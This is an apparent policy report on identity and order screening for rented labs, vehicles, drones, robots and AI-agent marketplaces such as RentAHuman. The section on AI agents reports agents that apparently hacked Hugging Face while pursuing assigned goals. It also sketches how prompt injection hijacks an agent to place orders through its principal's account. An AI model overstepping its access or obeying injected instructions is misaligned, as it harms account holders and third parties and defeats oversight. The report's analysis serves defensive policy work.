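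Universities already have committees that do some of this checking. Carnegie Mellon University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Policies and Procedures* (2013) set rules for research there with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. Remote work complicates this because the scientist and the machines may belong to different universities. The laboratories in the NSF network will need to agree on whose committee approves an experiment and how the other university confirms the approval.

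### Logs and a common standard

Investigators could use a cloud lab's detailed records after a suspected crime. Under Ginkgo's terms, the company generally keeps customers' information confidential but may disclose it when a court or government agency requires it. SIPRI's researchers warn that the stored data could also attract hackers, so laboratories have to protect detailed logs well.

Logs show what happened more clearly than why. In many countries, prosecutors in criminal export cases must prove that the exporter intended to break the law. SIPRI's team expect this to be difficult when a customer has only submitted code and a machine has run it. Evidence that the provider's staff had helped a customer avoid extra screening would make the provider's intent easier to prove. So would official outreach, because a company that had received an explanation of its duties could hardly claim ignorance.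 Providers could improve the record by asking customers to state an experiment's purpose in writing before it starts, since a false statement would itself be evidence.

Two RAND researchers, Lee and Del Castello, argued in November 2024 that biosecurity measures should be standard across cloud labs. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes a similar proposal for customer screening and a cloud lab security consortium modelled on how DNA makers regulate themselves. According to the roadmap, one reason for common rules across borders is that a scientist can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another.

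Cloud labs could probably organise faster than DNA makers did, because so few companies sell access. But any agreement would be voluntary, and a new company could enter the market without joining. The agreement would also leave out most CROs unless the members invited them.

The NSF could require university laboratories to check customers and review protocols as a condition of joining its publicly funded network, much as the new DNA policy attaches conditions to federal research money. The University of Maryland's planned laboratory belongs to an institute that the university runs with NIST, which is responsible for the new DNA screening standards. That laboratory would be a convenient place to test a standard for cloud labs before other laboratories adopt it.

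## What checks apply to people who hire drones, robots and vehicles?

Vehicle hire firms were renting dangerous machines to strangers long before anyone rented out drones or robots. Most of their checks are meant to ensure that the customer can drive, pays the bill and returns the vehicle. After terrorists drove hired vans and trucks into crowds, governments also wanted the firms to watch for customers who planned to use the vehicle as a weapon. Such a customer may have a valid licence and a working bank card, and has no reason to care about losing the deposit.

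### The British code for vehicle hire

Britain's Department for Transport sets counter-terrorism rules for aviation, shipping and railways, but not for vehicle hire. In 2018 it set up a voluntary scheme for hire companies. Its *Rental Vehicle Security Scheme guidance and code of practice* (2018) required each company that joined to sign a declaration, write a plan for meeting ten requirements and accept possible audits by the department.

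At the counter, the customer has to pay electronically, which links the hire to someone a bank has identified. Staff compare the photograph on the driving licence with the customer's face and record the licence number. They can also ask the driver for a single-use code to view the driver's official licence record. A customer who wants a large commercial vehicle should have an operator's licence, which staff can look up in a public register. For a van, staff should ask what the customer needs it for. The guidance also recommends helping customers choose the most suitable vehicle, partly because the conversation may reveal something suspicious.

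The company's duties continue after the handover. It should have a way to report suspicious behaviour, share rental records with the police when the law allows, and help them use a vehicle's security equipment during an investigation.

The department published the current version, *The Rental Vehicle Security Scheme code of practice* (2026), in April. The BVRLA, the industry's trade body, says the government republished the material without changing it much. The scheme now has separate codes for ordinary rental branches, car clubs (whose members share a fleet) and peer-to-peer platforms (where private owners rent out their own cars).

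| Measure | Rental branch | Car club | Peer-to-peer platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic payment only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff training on suspicious behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence and identity check | At each handover | At sign-up | At sign-up, for owner and renter |
| Repeat identity check | Not listed | Every 12 months | Every 12 months for active customers |
| Extra questions for commercial vehicles | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
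| Trackers or immobilisers, depending on risk | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

Car clubs and platforms can verify a new customer by having a trained employee or software compare a selfie with a photograph of the customer's licence. This replaces the identity check at a rental counter reasonably well, but nothing replaces the conversation with staff there. The codes for these two remote models, which most resemble online robot or drone rental, include no question about what the customer wants the vehicle for.

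The scheme is still voluntary, although the BVRLA includes it in its members' code of conduct. The guidance shows what a careful company can do, but neither version gives figures for hires refused, customers reported or attacks prevented, so it is little help in judging how effective the checks are.

### The vehicles hired before the New Year's Day attacks

On January 1, 2025, a man drove a rented Ford pickup down Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14 people. The same day, a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The man who had rented it shot himself just before the explosion and died inside. Both men had rented their vehicles through Turo, a peer-to-peer platform, according to The American Prospect (2026). The attacks appear to have been unrelated, and the FBI said the next day that it had found no definite link between them.

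Axios' *What to know about Turo* (2025) reported that Turo required renters to be at least 18, upload a valid driver's licence and provide an email address, a home address and a payment card. The company also said it "may check" a renter's credit report, insurance score and criminal record. It gave every renter a risk score, which its chief executive said used details such as the car's horsepower, its location and the time of booking (KSL's *Drivers in New Year's Day fatal car incidents had no red flags*).

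Two days after the attacks, Turo's chief executive, Haddad (2025), wrote that both renters had valid licences and clean criminal backgrounds. One was an honourably discharged veteran and the other a serving member of the Army's special forces. Haddad did not believe that anyone, including law enforcement, would have flagged either of them, and added that they could have boarded a plane or rented from a traditional company. This is Turo's own account, and the company did not answer when Bloomberg asked what risk scores the two men had received, according to Claims Journal (2025).

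A licence check compares a customer's details with the licensing authority's records, and a criminal record check looks for past convictions. Neither reveals what the customer plans to do, so someone who uses their real name and has no convictions will pass both, however well the company carries them out. A government watchlist could help only if the authorities already suspected the person.

The risk score has a related weakness. So few renters commit attacks that the software would have had almost none to learn from. There could have been enough thefts and other serious incidents for it to find patterns in. Haddad wrote that fewer than 0.1 percent of Turo's 27 million trips had ended in a serious incident, which could still mean thousands of trips.

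The American Prospect found that if a Turo owner and renter agree to a "contactless" pickup, the renter may never have to prove that they are the person on the licence. A selfie check like the one in the British code would help against someone using another person's licence. It would have made no difference in New Orleans or Las Vegas if, as Turo says, the renters used their own licences.

Meeting the customer in person has also failed to expose an attacker. On October 31, 2017, Sayfullo Saipov rented a pickup from a Home Depot store in New Jersey and drove straight to a Manhattan bicycle path, where he killed eight people and injured 11, according to a New York court ruling. The FBI had already circulated a list of warning signs for truck rentals. According to a later New York decision, *Grandelli v City of New York*, an employee had rented a truck to Saipov twice, and none of the listed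 signs was present either time.

A company that asks what a vehicle is for may still catch a customer whose answer makes no sense. The question would be more useful to a drone company, which can compare the answer with the exact place the customer wants to fly over. A vehicle hire firm usually doesn't know where the customer is going.

### Owners, operators and clients of drones

A drone flight can involve the drone's owner, an operator who flies it or employs the pilot, and a client who pays for the flight and receives the pictures or parcel. A hobbyist may be all three. When an insurer orders pictures of a roof, the survey company is often both owner and operator, and the insurer is only the client.

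In the United States, owners must register any drone that weighs more than 0.55 pounds with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency can also track drones through Remote ID, according to UAS Vision's *Beijing Bans Drone Sales as Rest of World Buys Chinese Drones*. During a flight, a drone with Remote ID broadcasts an identification number, its own position and the position of its pilot or take-off point. As with a car's number plate, a passer-by usually can't identify the owner from the number, but the authorities can match it to a registered owner. If that owner is a survey company, investigators then have to ask the company who ordered the flight.

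Most commercial drones must stay within sight of the pilot or a chain of observers. A company that wants to fly farther generally needs an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. In August 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed rules, known as Part 108, that would make these flights routine. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk work. Those with larger fleets or heavier drones would need a certificate and face closer supervision.

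The TSA would vet the people who could turn a drone to harmful use. Commercial UAV News quotes the proposal's list:

- supervisors of the operation
- flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary
- anyone with unescorted access to the drone
- anyone with unescorted access to its cargo
- anyone with unescorted access to its controls or flight path

They could be checked against government watchlists and immigration records, and their fingerprints could be checked against criminal records. Crowell & Moring's *Securing the Skies* (2025) reports an estimated fee of $244 and about an hour and a half of each person's time. The agencies also asked for comments on whether to vet the people who own or control drone companies, as the TSA already does with the owners of some firms that arrange air cargo without flying it themselves.

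Package delivery companies would also need a security programme approved by the TSA. The programme might include screening cargo for dangerous items, a form of order screening that could stop a harmful parcel regardless of who sent it. The TSA said it might extend the requirement to other kinds of flight.

Some in the industry objected that vetting everyone who might touch a package would go too far. Autonomy Global's *Balancing Security and Scalability* gives the example of a shop whose staff, including teenage part-timers, might all need background checks because they could handle a parcel awaiting a drone. The customer who ordered the delivery would not need a check.

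The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, which summarises the proposal ("BVLOS" stands for "beyond visual line of sight"), mentions no duty to identify clients either. Two of the proposed measures could help, though. The FAA would have to approve the area where an operator wants to fly, and the operator would have to record each flight's path, purpose and staff. The records' usefulness would depend on how much detail the FAA required. If the purpose were recorded only as "aerial survey", an investigator still wouldn't know who ordered the survey or why.

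The rules were still not final in early December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3 that the FAA's version had been under White House review since July 10, and that Congress had given the agency until December 7 to issue it. The TSA is preparing its own rule. Its *Notice Soliciting Representatives for Technical Roundtables on Security of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) says that after both rules come out, the agency will hold closed meetings with operators and trade associations to help it write model security programmes. Those programmes would be a natural place for a client check, if the TSA wanted one. Because the meetings will deal with sensitive security information, the public may learn little about what the operators already do.

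### China's real-name rules

China has gone further in tying drones to named people. Since May 1, 2026, two national standards have required owners to register new drones under their real names before activating them (Caixin Global's *China to Require Real-Name Registration for All New Drones* (2025)). UAS Vision reports that pilots must link their drones to an official identity document or a mobile phone number, and that the drones send flight data to the government. American drones instead broadcast their identity to whoever is nearby, so the Chinese system gives the authorities a fuller record of flights that nobody thought suspicious at the time.

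Shanghai requires drone owners and users to register under their real names, and operators to hold suitable qualifications, according to the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (2026). Somebody who hires a drone and flies it would therefore have to register, even though someone else owns it. Someone who pays a company to do the flying is not obviously a user. By the end of 2025 the city had about 220,000 registered drones and nearly 800 registered drone businesses, which together made more than 3.2 million flights a year.

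Beijing has banned the sale and rental of drones since May 1. Caixin Global's *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1* (2026) describes it as the first Chinese city to impose such restrictions. The rules also forbid people to bring drones or their main components into the city, whether by courier, by freight or in their luggage (DRONELIFE (2026)). Existing owners had three months to register with the local police. Those who registered before May 1 can still take their drones in and out of the city, but every flight needs permission, according to AFP's *China to ban drone sales in capital over security fears* (2026).

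Beijing's rules remove the need to judge individual renters, but they also shut out all the honest ones. Even people who still own a drone may struggle to fly it. Some Chinese owners have complained on social media that local police turn down most flight requests, UAS Vision reports.

None of these American or Chinese rules clearly requires a drone company to find out who its client is. Beijing's permission system comes closest in practice because an official must approve each flight, but the approval covers only the flight and the operator. A client elsewhere in China, or in the United States, could be known only to the company that took the booking.

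A regulator could close the gap without vetting every homeowner who wants a roof photographed. It already licenses or registers operators, and could require them to record the client's name alongside the flight's purpose. It could also require fuller checks for flights near sensitive sites. Operators are well placed to do these checks because they know the location in advance and can refuse to fly.

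### Robots and the 2022 pledge

Ground robots have no equivalent of Remote ID, and someone who rents one in the United States does not have to register it with the federal government. Much of the rental business consists of long contracts for robots that clean floors or move goods around warehouses. The supplier often installs and services these robots, so its staff see where they work. Suppliers learn less about how a robot is used when the hire is short. But when businesses in China hire humanoid robots by the day for shows and promotions, a technician often comes too and can see what the customer does with them.

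Boston Dynamics, the American maker of a four-legged robot called Spot, described its sales checks in February 2021. An art collective called MSCHF had mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and was preparing to let strangers control it over the internet. The company said it compared every purchaser with US government lists of denied parties. Its terms of sale also required customers to obey the law and forbade them to use the robot to harm or intimidate people or animals. A customer who broke the terms would lose the warranty, repairs and updates.

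The denied-party check would not have helped here, because MSCHF was a known customer with an unwelcome plan. It also would not have identified the members of the public who would operate the robot. The penalty was designed for owners, who need their robot to work for years. Someone who rents a robot for an afternoon has no warranty to lose, so a rental company would have to rely on a deposit, a technician on site or the ability to disable the machine remotely.

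In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against putting weapons on general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their robots or help anyone else do so, to review customers' intended uses carefully "when possible", and to look for technical features that could reduce the risk.

Unlike most checks on hired machines, the promise to review intended uses goes beyond verifying identity. However, the letter dealt only with weapons, so it did not cover customers who wanted a robot for spying or smuggling. It applied to the makers but not to the companies that buy their robots and rent them out. It also created no auditor and required no reports, so outsiders cannot count how many customers the signatories have questioned or refused.

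A later incident shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge compliance. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a military exercise with Cambodia. Reporters noticed that it resembled a Unitree model. The footage did not show who had sold the robot to the army or what the buyer had said it was for. Unitree might have broken its promise, or a reseller might have supplied a machine that Unitree had sold for a harmless purpose. To keep track of its robots, a signatory would have to make resellers and rental companies review their customers too.

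### Who pays when a renter does harm

A rental company has more reason to check its customers if it may have to pay for harm they cause. In American law, the most relevant claim is negligent entrustment, under which someone who supplies an object can be liable if they knew, or should have known, that the recipient was likely to use it dangerously. Renting a car to a visibly drunk customer would be an obvious case.

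Victims of the 2017 Manhattan attack brought this claim against Home Depot. New York Appellate Digest's *Home Depot Rented a Truck to a Man Who Drove the Truck* reports that an appeals court reversed a lower court's decision and ruled for the company. According to *Grandelli*, nothing showed that Home Depot knew or should have known what Saipov intended.

The court's use of the FBI's warning signs shows that once officials publish such a list, a court can compare it with what happened at the rental counter. A company has a good defence if its staff looked for the signs and found none, but not if they ignored an obvious one. No comparable list seems to be in general use for rented robots or drone flights, which makes it harder to say what a company should have noticed. An agreed list could give careful companies some legal protection and careless ones a reason to improve.

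The rule may also tempt some companies to ask customers fewer questions, because a clerk who hears something alarming about a customer's plans can no longer claim ignorance. The words "should have known" are meant to stop companies from benefiting by not asking, but they help only where a court thinks a reasonable company would have asked.

The Graves Amendment, a federal law passed in 2005, limits other claims against vehicle rental companies. Before then, some states made a vehicle's owner pay for accidents caused by whoever was driving. The amendment protects rental companies from this liability unless they were themselves negligent or committed a crime, according to a ruling published by New York Courts. In April 2026, a decision by New York's highest court strengthened the companies' position, but they can still face claims for negligent entrustment (CCJ's *NY truck rental decision bolsters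 rental agencies vs. liability claims*).

The exception for a company's own negligence lets plaintiffs argue that skipping a check was negligent. In a later Home Depot case published by New York Courts, the plaintiff argued that the company had lost its protection by accepting a renter's insurance policy number, which may have been made up, without verifying it. If courts widely accepted that argument, rental companies would have a strong reason to verify the information they request or stop requesting it.

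Courts have been reluctant to require background checks that a business never promised. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by the family of an Uber driver killed by a passenger. According to the Associated Press (2022), the judge thought that Uber had no duty to screen passengers, and that the killing would not have been foreseeable enough even if Uber had known about the passenger's robbery conviction from 21 years earlier. A robot rental platform could make a similar argument if a customer with an old conviction misused a machine.

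The Graves Amendment covers only motor vehicles, so companies that rent out drones or warehouse robots have to rely on other law. Their liability also depends on who operates the machine. If the customer does, a victim would probably have to show that the company was careless in handing it over. If the company's own pilot flies the drone, the company has carried out the harmful act itself, and a victim may not need to show that. Companies that fly the drones themselves should therefore have more reason to question a client than companies that only hand over the equipment.

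After the New Orleans attack, victims and a bereaved father sued the city and two contractors in two early lawsuits. They alleged that officials had received repeated warnings about the street, including a contractor's April 2024 scenario in which the model of pickup later used in the attack turned onto Bourbon Street and hit pedestrians, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges City Failed to Protect Revelers in New Orleans Truck Attack* (2025). Their complaint points to a defence that does not depend on recognising the attacker, since a good barrier stops a truck whoever has rented it. Guarded sites can take similar precautions against drones.

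Other victims sued Travelers, the insurance company that works with Turo. Insurers can put pressure on rental companies by refusing cover or charging more when checks are poor, but they are likely to apply less pressure if they stand to lose less. In December 2025, New York cut the minimum liability cover for peer-to-peer rentals from $1.25 million to $75,000 for one injured person and $150,000 for two or more, according to The American Prospect. The old minimum was by far the highest in the country, and supporters said the change would make rentals cheaper. One opponent in the state assembly argued that it would also make the cars more attractive to criminals, who would have less to fear from the insurance bill. The lower minimum seems unlikely to influence someone planning a suicide attack, but it could affect how carefully a platform checks its customers.

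## Who is the customer when an AI agent or a borrowed account places the order?

An identity check establishes, at best, who opened an account and when. Later orders come from whoever controls the account at the time, and the provider usually sees only that an order came with the right password or software key.

A property manager passes every check at a drone company, then tells an AI agent to book a survey of a certain roof. If the agent does only that, she is the customer, and the checks on her are as useful as if she had filled in the form herself. If she instead asks the agent to find out why a building leaks, it might also book a flight over the neighbour's garden. Her name is real and her purpose is harmless, so no check on her would have predicted the extra flight. Someone would have to notice it in the order, unless she had limited what the agent could book. If she rented her login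 to a stranger, or a thief stole it, the company's records would name the wrong person, however carefully it had checked her at sign-up.

An outsider can sometimes take over an agent without the password. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. The attacker can then place an order through the principal's own account and software.

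AI agents have already overstepped in tests. In August 2026, Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt about two recent cases: OpenAI's tools hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models did something similar. He objected to calling the agents rogue, because they were pursuing their assigned goals by whatever means worked. For the same reason, an agent with access to a rental service could place an order its principal never imagined.

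### The RentAHuman study

The most detailed evidence about orders placed by software comes from RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people to run errands. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 task postings publicly visible on February 20, 2026, less than three weeks after the site launched. The postings had places for 12,049 workers.

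Ninety-nine of the postings, or 32.7 percent, came through channels built for software, with 52 using the site's API and 47 using a connector that gives AI models access to outside tools. The other 204 came through the ordinary website. The researchers inferred that the site records the channel at login, so a poster could not simply claim a different one. But a program can also operate a web browser, so the true share from software may be higher.

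The channel shows how a posting reached the site but not who thought of the task, since a person can also use an API key. The researchers found several signs of automation. In the software channels, about 42 percent of consecutive postings arrived less than a minute apart, compared with 17 percent on the website. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some postings listed an address for results that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person. Software probably sent these postings, but none of the signs proves that an AI chose any task. A person could have written all 20 of that account's tasks and had a script upload them.

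Journalists who looked for independent agents on the site often found people. Becher cites a WIRED reporter who tried to get work there and found company founders closely directing supposedly autonomous bots to promote their start-ups. Futurism's *Liberation Day* describes a publicity stunt in which an agent had human handlers. According to Artificial Studio (2026), the German newspaper Die Zeit traced people whom an AI agent had supposedly hired through the site, and found that no agent had contacted them and that the deals had taken place elsewhere. The newspaper also wrote to the agent through RentAHuman and waited more than a week for answers. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reports that job seekers filled the board with advertisements for themselves within a week of the launch.

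Workers had little way to tell who was hiring them. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from the software channels. One account appeared under three different names.

The two researchers separately judged whether each of the 303 postings was a security concern. They report 24 disagreements and a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two figures are inconsistent, because with 24 disagreements kappa could not be higher than about 0.84. It would be about 0.72 if a sixth of the postings were abusive, as the final count implies. The researchers still agreed fairly well, but less than the reported kappa suggests.

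The researchers sorted the abuse into six kinds: fraudulent accounts, impersonation, gathering information about people and places, fake popularity on social media, getting around login checks, and misuse of referral bonuses. They defined abuse broadly, counting errands that are harmless in themselves because the same arrangement could serve a worse purpose. Seven of the 12 information-gathering postings came from an automated system that asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The researchers also counted a request to bring a cold drink to someone in Barcelona at an exact time. Their worry is reasonable, but including such postings makes the count of abuse hard to interpret.

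The researchers then wrote seven simple screening rules, based on a posting's wording, its price and the number of workers wanted, and applied them to the same 303 postings. The rules flagged all 51 postings that the researchers had labelled as abusive, plus one false positive.

The rules would probably perform worse on a new set of postings. The researchers wrote them after settling the labels, so they could fit the rules to answers they already knew. They say this order prevented circularity, and it did keep the rules from influencing most of the labels. In two borderline cases, though, they confirmed the label only after a rule had flagged the posting. They also left obvious tests and spam out of the false positives. The published categories add up to only 35 postings, not 51, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

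A posting is also only a request, and workers had filled fewer than 3 percent of the available places. About 92 percent of the tasks did not require workers to go to a particular place. More than half of the postings dated from launch week, when people were trying out a much-publicised site. The study therefore provides little evidence of how common requests for dubious work are today, but it does show that they arrived almost as soon as the site opened and that even crude order screening could have caught the most obvious ones.

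### The platform's checks since February

API Evangelist's July 2026 profile of RentAHuman, *Rentahuman*, lists nine rate limits on agents and a set of spending controls for their wallets. Mehta and Deshkumar had recommended limiting how quickly an account could post tasks, though some of the listed controls may have existed before their study.

The site collects much less information about who controls an agent. According to its developer instructions, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, an agent can register with only a name and an email address. The user can instead link the agent to a human operator's account. Each agent gets an identifier derived from a cryptographic key, which makes it hard for another program to impersonate the agent. A matching identifier shows that two orders came from someone with the same key, but not who that person is. One user can also hold several of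 these identities.

The payment step may reveal more about the customer. Booking through a standard account produces a link to a card checkout, which ties the order to a cardholder. Enterprise accounts pay after the work is done, and API Evangelist reports that the site also accepts a cryptocurrency. The instructions require accounts to be verified before they can create extra keys, but don't explain what the verification involves.

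RentAHuman has been able to screen its workers while asking little of the people who hire them. In early December 2026, its page *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles and advised hirers to look at a worker's verification before choosing. The page mentioned no equivalent check on hirers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* reports that a lawyer who tried to register as a worker from Iran learned that the site did not offer tasks there.

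RentAHuman may also have few people to read orders. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile by the start-up's investor, lists a team of three. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, citing WIRED, reports that the company was handling disputes manually and using paid verification to reduce scams. None of these accounts establishes whether anyone screens the postings before workers see them.

RentHuman, a similar marketplace, gives customers a software key only after manual approval, usually within a day, according to its listing on Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents. A small platform can manage this, and it means that a person has looked at each account before an agent can use it. But the approval comes at the beginning, and the agent may later change hands or behave differently.

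### Rented courier accounts in Britain

Food-delivery companies in Britain had trouble with borrowed accounts before AI agents could hire anyone. The companies checked each courier's identity and right to work when the courier opened an account. Most couriers were self-employed, and their contracts allowed them to send a substitute. Some rented their accounts to people who had not passed the checks, including people with no legal right to work. Customers could then see one courier's name in the app while someone else brought the meal.

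In 2024 the three largest companies, Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat, moved to extend right-to-work checks to substitutes, but account renting continued. In the summer of 2025 they promised the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, to increase their use of facial checks on couriers already working. The government also agreed to give them the locations of hotels housing asylum seekers so they could look for suspicious patterns of account use nearby.

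The Home Office reported that its officers stopped 1,780 people and arrested 280 of them in one week of July 2025, in an operation aimed at illegal working by delivery riders. That 16 percent arrest rate does not measure how many couriers rent accounts, because officers chose where to look and people can work illegally without renting an account.

Britain has since tightened the law, extending right-to-work rules to gig, agency and contract workers on October 1, 2026. *Right to Work changes in new Home Office draft, coming 1 October* (Croft, 2026) outlined the change for employers beforehand. At the end of November, *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that parcel companies were facing closer scrutiny over the Christmas period. The new rules give companies a stronger reason to know who works for them, but it is too early to tell whether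 fewer couriers now rent out their accounts.

The same trade exists in online work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for people who train AI models from home, and says the companies that provide this work are losing control of who does it. A sign-up check can create such a market, because an account that has already passed becomes worth paying for once the company refuses some people. A stricter check may make these accounts more valuable.

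Rental companies should expect borrowed accounts if they tighten their own checks, and will find them harder to detect than delivery companies do. A courier has to appear in person, so an app can compare the courier's face with the account photograph during a shift. A cloud lab's customer may be in another country, and an AI agent has no face to compare.

### Checking again after sign-up

A provider can still ask the account holder to confirm their identity from time to time, as British car clubs do. It would learn more by asking when someone places a sensitive order. If an agent booked a flight near a guarded site, for example, a drone company could ask the verified account holder to approve it. This would catch an agent that had exceeded its instructions, as long as the account holder read the request first. It would also make a stolen account less useful, but it would help less with a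 rented account, because the owner has a reason to cooperate with the borrower.

Prolific, a company that finds participants for online research, verifies their identity documents before admitting them and offers researchers a check for AI agents inside each study. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, researchers receive double the cost of any submission that this check flags. The guarantee shows that Prolific doesn't expect its entry check to be enough. But because it pays only for flagged submissions, it doesn't show how many agents go undetected.

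A rental company that welcomes AI agents needs to know whose agent is placing the order and what that person has allowed it to do.

### Agent identifiers and signed permission

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI systems carry identifiers, which could link a particular copy to information such as its incident history. A drone company that had trouble with an agent could then recognise it next time or warn a competitor. RentAHuman's key-based identifiers illustrate why an identifier must also be tied to something harder to replace, such as a verified person or company. If a user can get a new identifier for free, banning the old one achieves little.

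In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues suggested a way to link an AI agent to the user who authorised it. Their design extends the systems that already let people use one account to log in to many websites. It uses three linked credentials: one identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation credential records that the user has authorised this agent and sets limits on what it may do. The provider can check all three before accepting an order and refuse anything outside the limits.

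In the drone example, the property manager could authorise flights over one address, up to a certain price, until the end of the month. The company's software would reject the flight over the neighbour's garden without anyone having to judge whether it was suspicious. The method works best when the limit is as easy to state as an address or a price. If a customer authorised "experiments related to my vaccine project", a cloud lab would still have to decide whether a new protocol fell within that limit.

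The payment industry has gone furthest in applying these ideas. In 2025 Mastercard introduced Agent Pay, which gives registered agents special payment credentials instead of the customer's card number. Visa followed with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents sign their messages to online shops so the shops can tell them from unwanted bots. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, uses signed records called mandates to show what a user authorised an agent to buy.

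All three deal mainly with fraud and disputed payments. They can help show that a cardholder agreed to a purchase, and a rental company could use that evidence to link an order to its principal. They don't assess whether the purchase could harm anyone else, and a card network has no particular reason to know why a customer wants an aerial photograph.

NIST, the US agency that is writing the new DNA screening standards, has started work on the wider problem of identifying software agents and controlling what they are authorised to do. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on this and asked for comments on using existing identity standards. A common standard would help small providers most, because a drone company with ten employees can't assess a different form of proof from every AI developer.

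Some controls work on the customer's side. According to Sazabi's *RentAHuman*, users who connect Sazabi's AI agent to the errand marketplace can make the connection read-only, so that the agent can search for workers but not hire them, or switch individual tools on and off. Mehta and Deshkumar want connectors in general to require a person's approval before an agent orders anything in a high-risk category. They also want the marketplace to ask for approval when a task exceeds set thresholds, and to tell workers accurately whether a posting came from software.

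Limits that customers set on their own agents protect careful customers from an agent that does more than they intended, but a customer who wants to do harm can leave them off. Signed delegation has the same weakness, since a malicious customer can sign a permission for the harmful order. The signature then helps only investigators, who could trace the order to a verified person. The provider does not always need to hold that person's name, because some credentials can prove that a customer has passed a check without revealing who they are.

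### The legal status of an agent's order

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be a party to a contract or pay damages. The JURIST commentary suggests that when an agent hires a worker through RentAHuman, the other party could be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform. It argues that no contract law was written for this arrangement.

Under the US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Nearly every state has a similar law, under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If a property manager's AI agent books the roof survey she asked for, she will almost certainly have to pay.

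The flight over the garden is a harder case. When a human employee makes an unauthorised deal, the employer may still be bound if it gave the other side reason to think the employee had authority. Legislators wrote the American statutes with much simpler programs in mind, and courts have rarely had to decide how far the same reasoning applies to an agent that interprets a broad goal for itself. A provision in the United Nations trade law commission's 2024 model law on automated contracting would stop a provider from relying on an agent's action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the provider knew or should have known that. A model law has no force until a country adopts it. But signed limits would have another use under such a provision, because a company that had received them could hardly claim it didn't know the garden was off limits.

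Responsibility for a crime is less settled. The JURIST commentary points out that criminal liability generally depends on intent, knowledge or recklessness, but an agent with a broad goal can produce an unlawful instruction that its principal never wrote or foresaw. The worker who carries out the instruction may not know its purpose either. American courts have begun to rule out blaming the software. Techdirt reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in the summer of 2026 that a person, not an AI tool, "accesses" a computer under the federal hacking law. It can still be difficult to establish which person did so.

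When someone borrows an account, a person chooses the order, but the provider's records identify somebody else. A rental company can partly address this in its terms by making account holders responsible for everything ordered through their accounts by their agents or by people they lend the account to. The company would then have somebody to sue, and account holders would have a reason not to share their logins. The terms would not help anyone find the borrower if the account holder never learned the borrower's real name.

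## Can screening work when a job is divided among vendors?

A company can check a customer and an order carefully, correctly find nothing suspicious, and still supply part of something harmful. If one drone operator photographs the front of a warehouse and another photographs the back for the same customer, neither knows that the customer now has pictures of the whole site. Stricter checks at either company might not help, because neither knows about the other's job.

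The DNA industry has worked on this problem for longer than the rental businesses have. In *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026), Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, point out that American guidance has each provider examine each order separately. Split orders can therefore go unnoticed. A customer refused by one company can try another, which the MITRE team call "venue shopping". A customer who buys through a reseller may remain unknown to the company that makes the DNA.

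### The 1918 influenza test

In a test published in 2024, 36 of 38 DNA providers supplied parts of the 1918 influenza virus's genome that together were enough to reconstruct it. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) say in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that the companies had no way to know that others were supplying the rest. Kevin Esvelt, a member of Baum's team, also helped run the test.

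The IGSC, the DNA makers' consortium, objected that the companies knew the orders were connected with MIT. According to Epstein and colleagues, it also said its members had correctly screened both the sequences and the customer.

Both sides may be right. The test reveals little about how companies would treat a stranger, but it shows that many decisions, each reasonable on its own, can lead to a result that nobody reviewed.

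The test also shows that customer screening depends on order screening when people buy DNA. Companies ask for proof of a legitimate purpose only when the sequence in an order raises concern. If no single order does, nobody asks the customer what the whole project is for.

An IFP essay reports that several unpublished studies, done with industry and government involvement, also found current screening too weak to stop a determined buyer. Its writers helped with one of these studies and reviewed evidence from two more. Because the studies are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell how much of the weakness lay in checking customers and how much in checking sequences.

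### After a refusal

Refusing an order protects the public only if the customer gives up or someone looks into it. Until this year, American guidance encouraged but didn't require DNA companies to report suspicious orders to the FBI, and never clearly defined "suspicious". Once the November 2026 policy's reporting requirement takes effect, investigators will hear about more refusals, but the next company the customer tries may still not know about the earlier refusal.

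The International Gene Synthesis Consortium encourages its members to warn one another about problem orders and customers. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reports that they rarely do so, and that companies may be uncomfortable sharing sensitive customer information.

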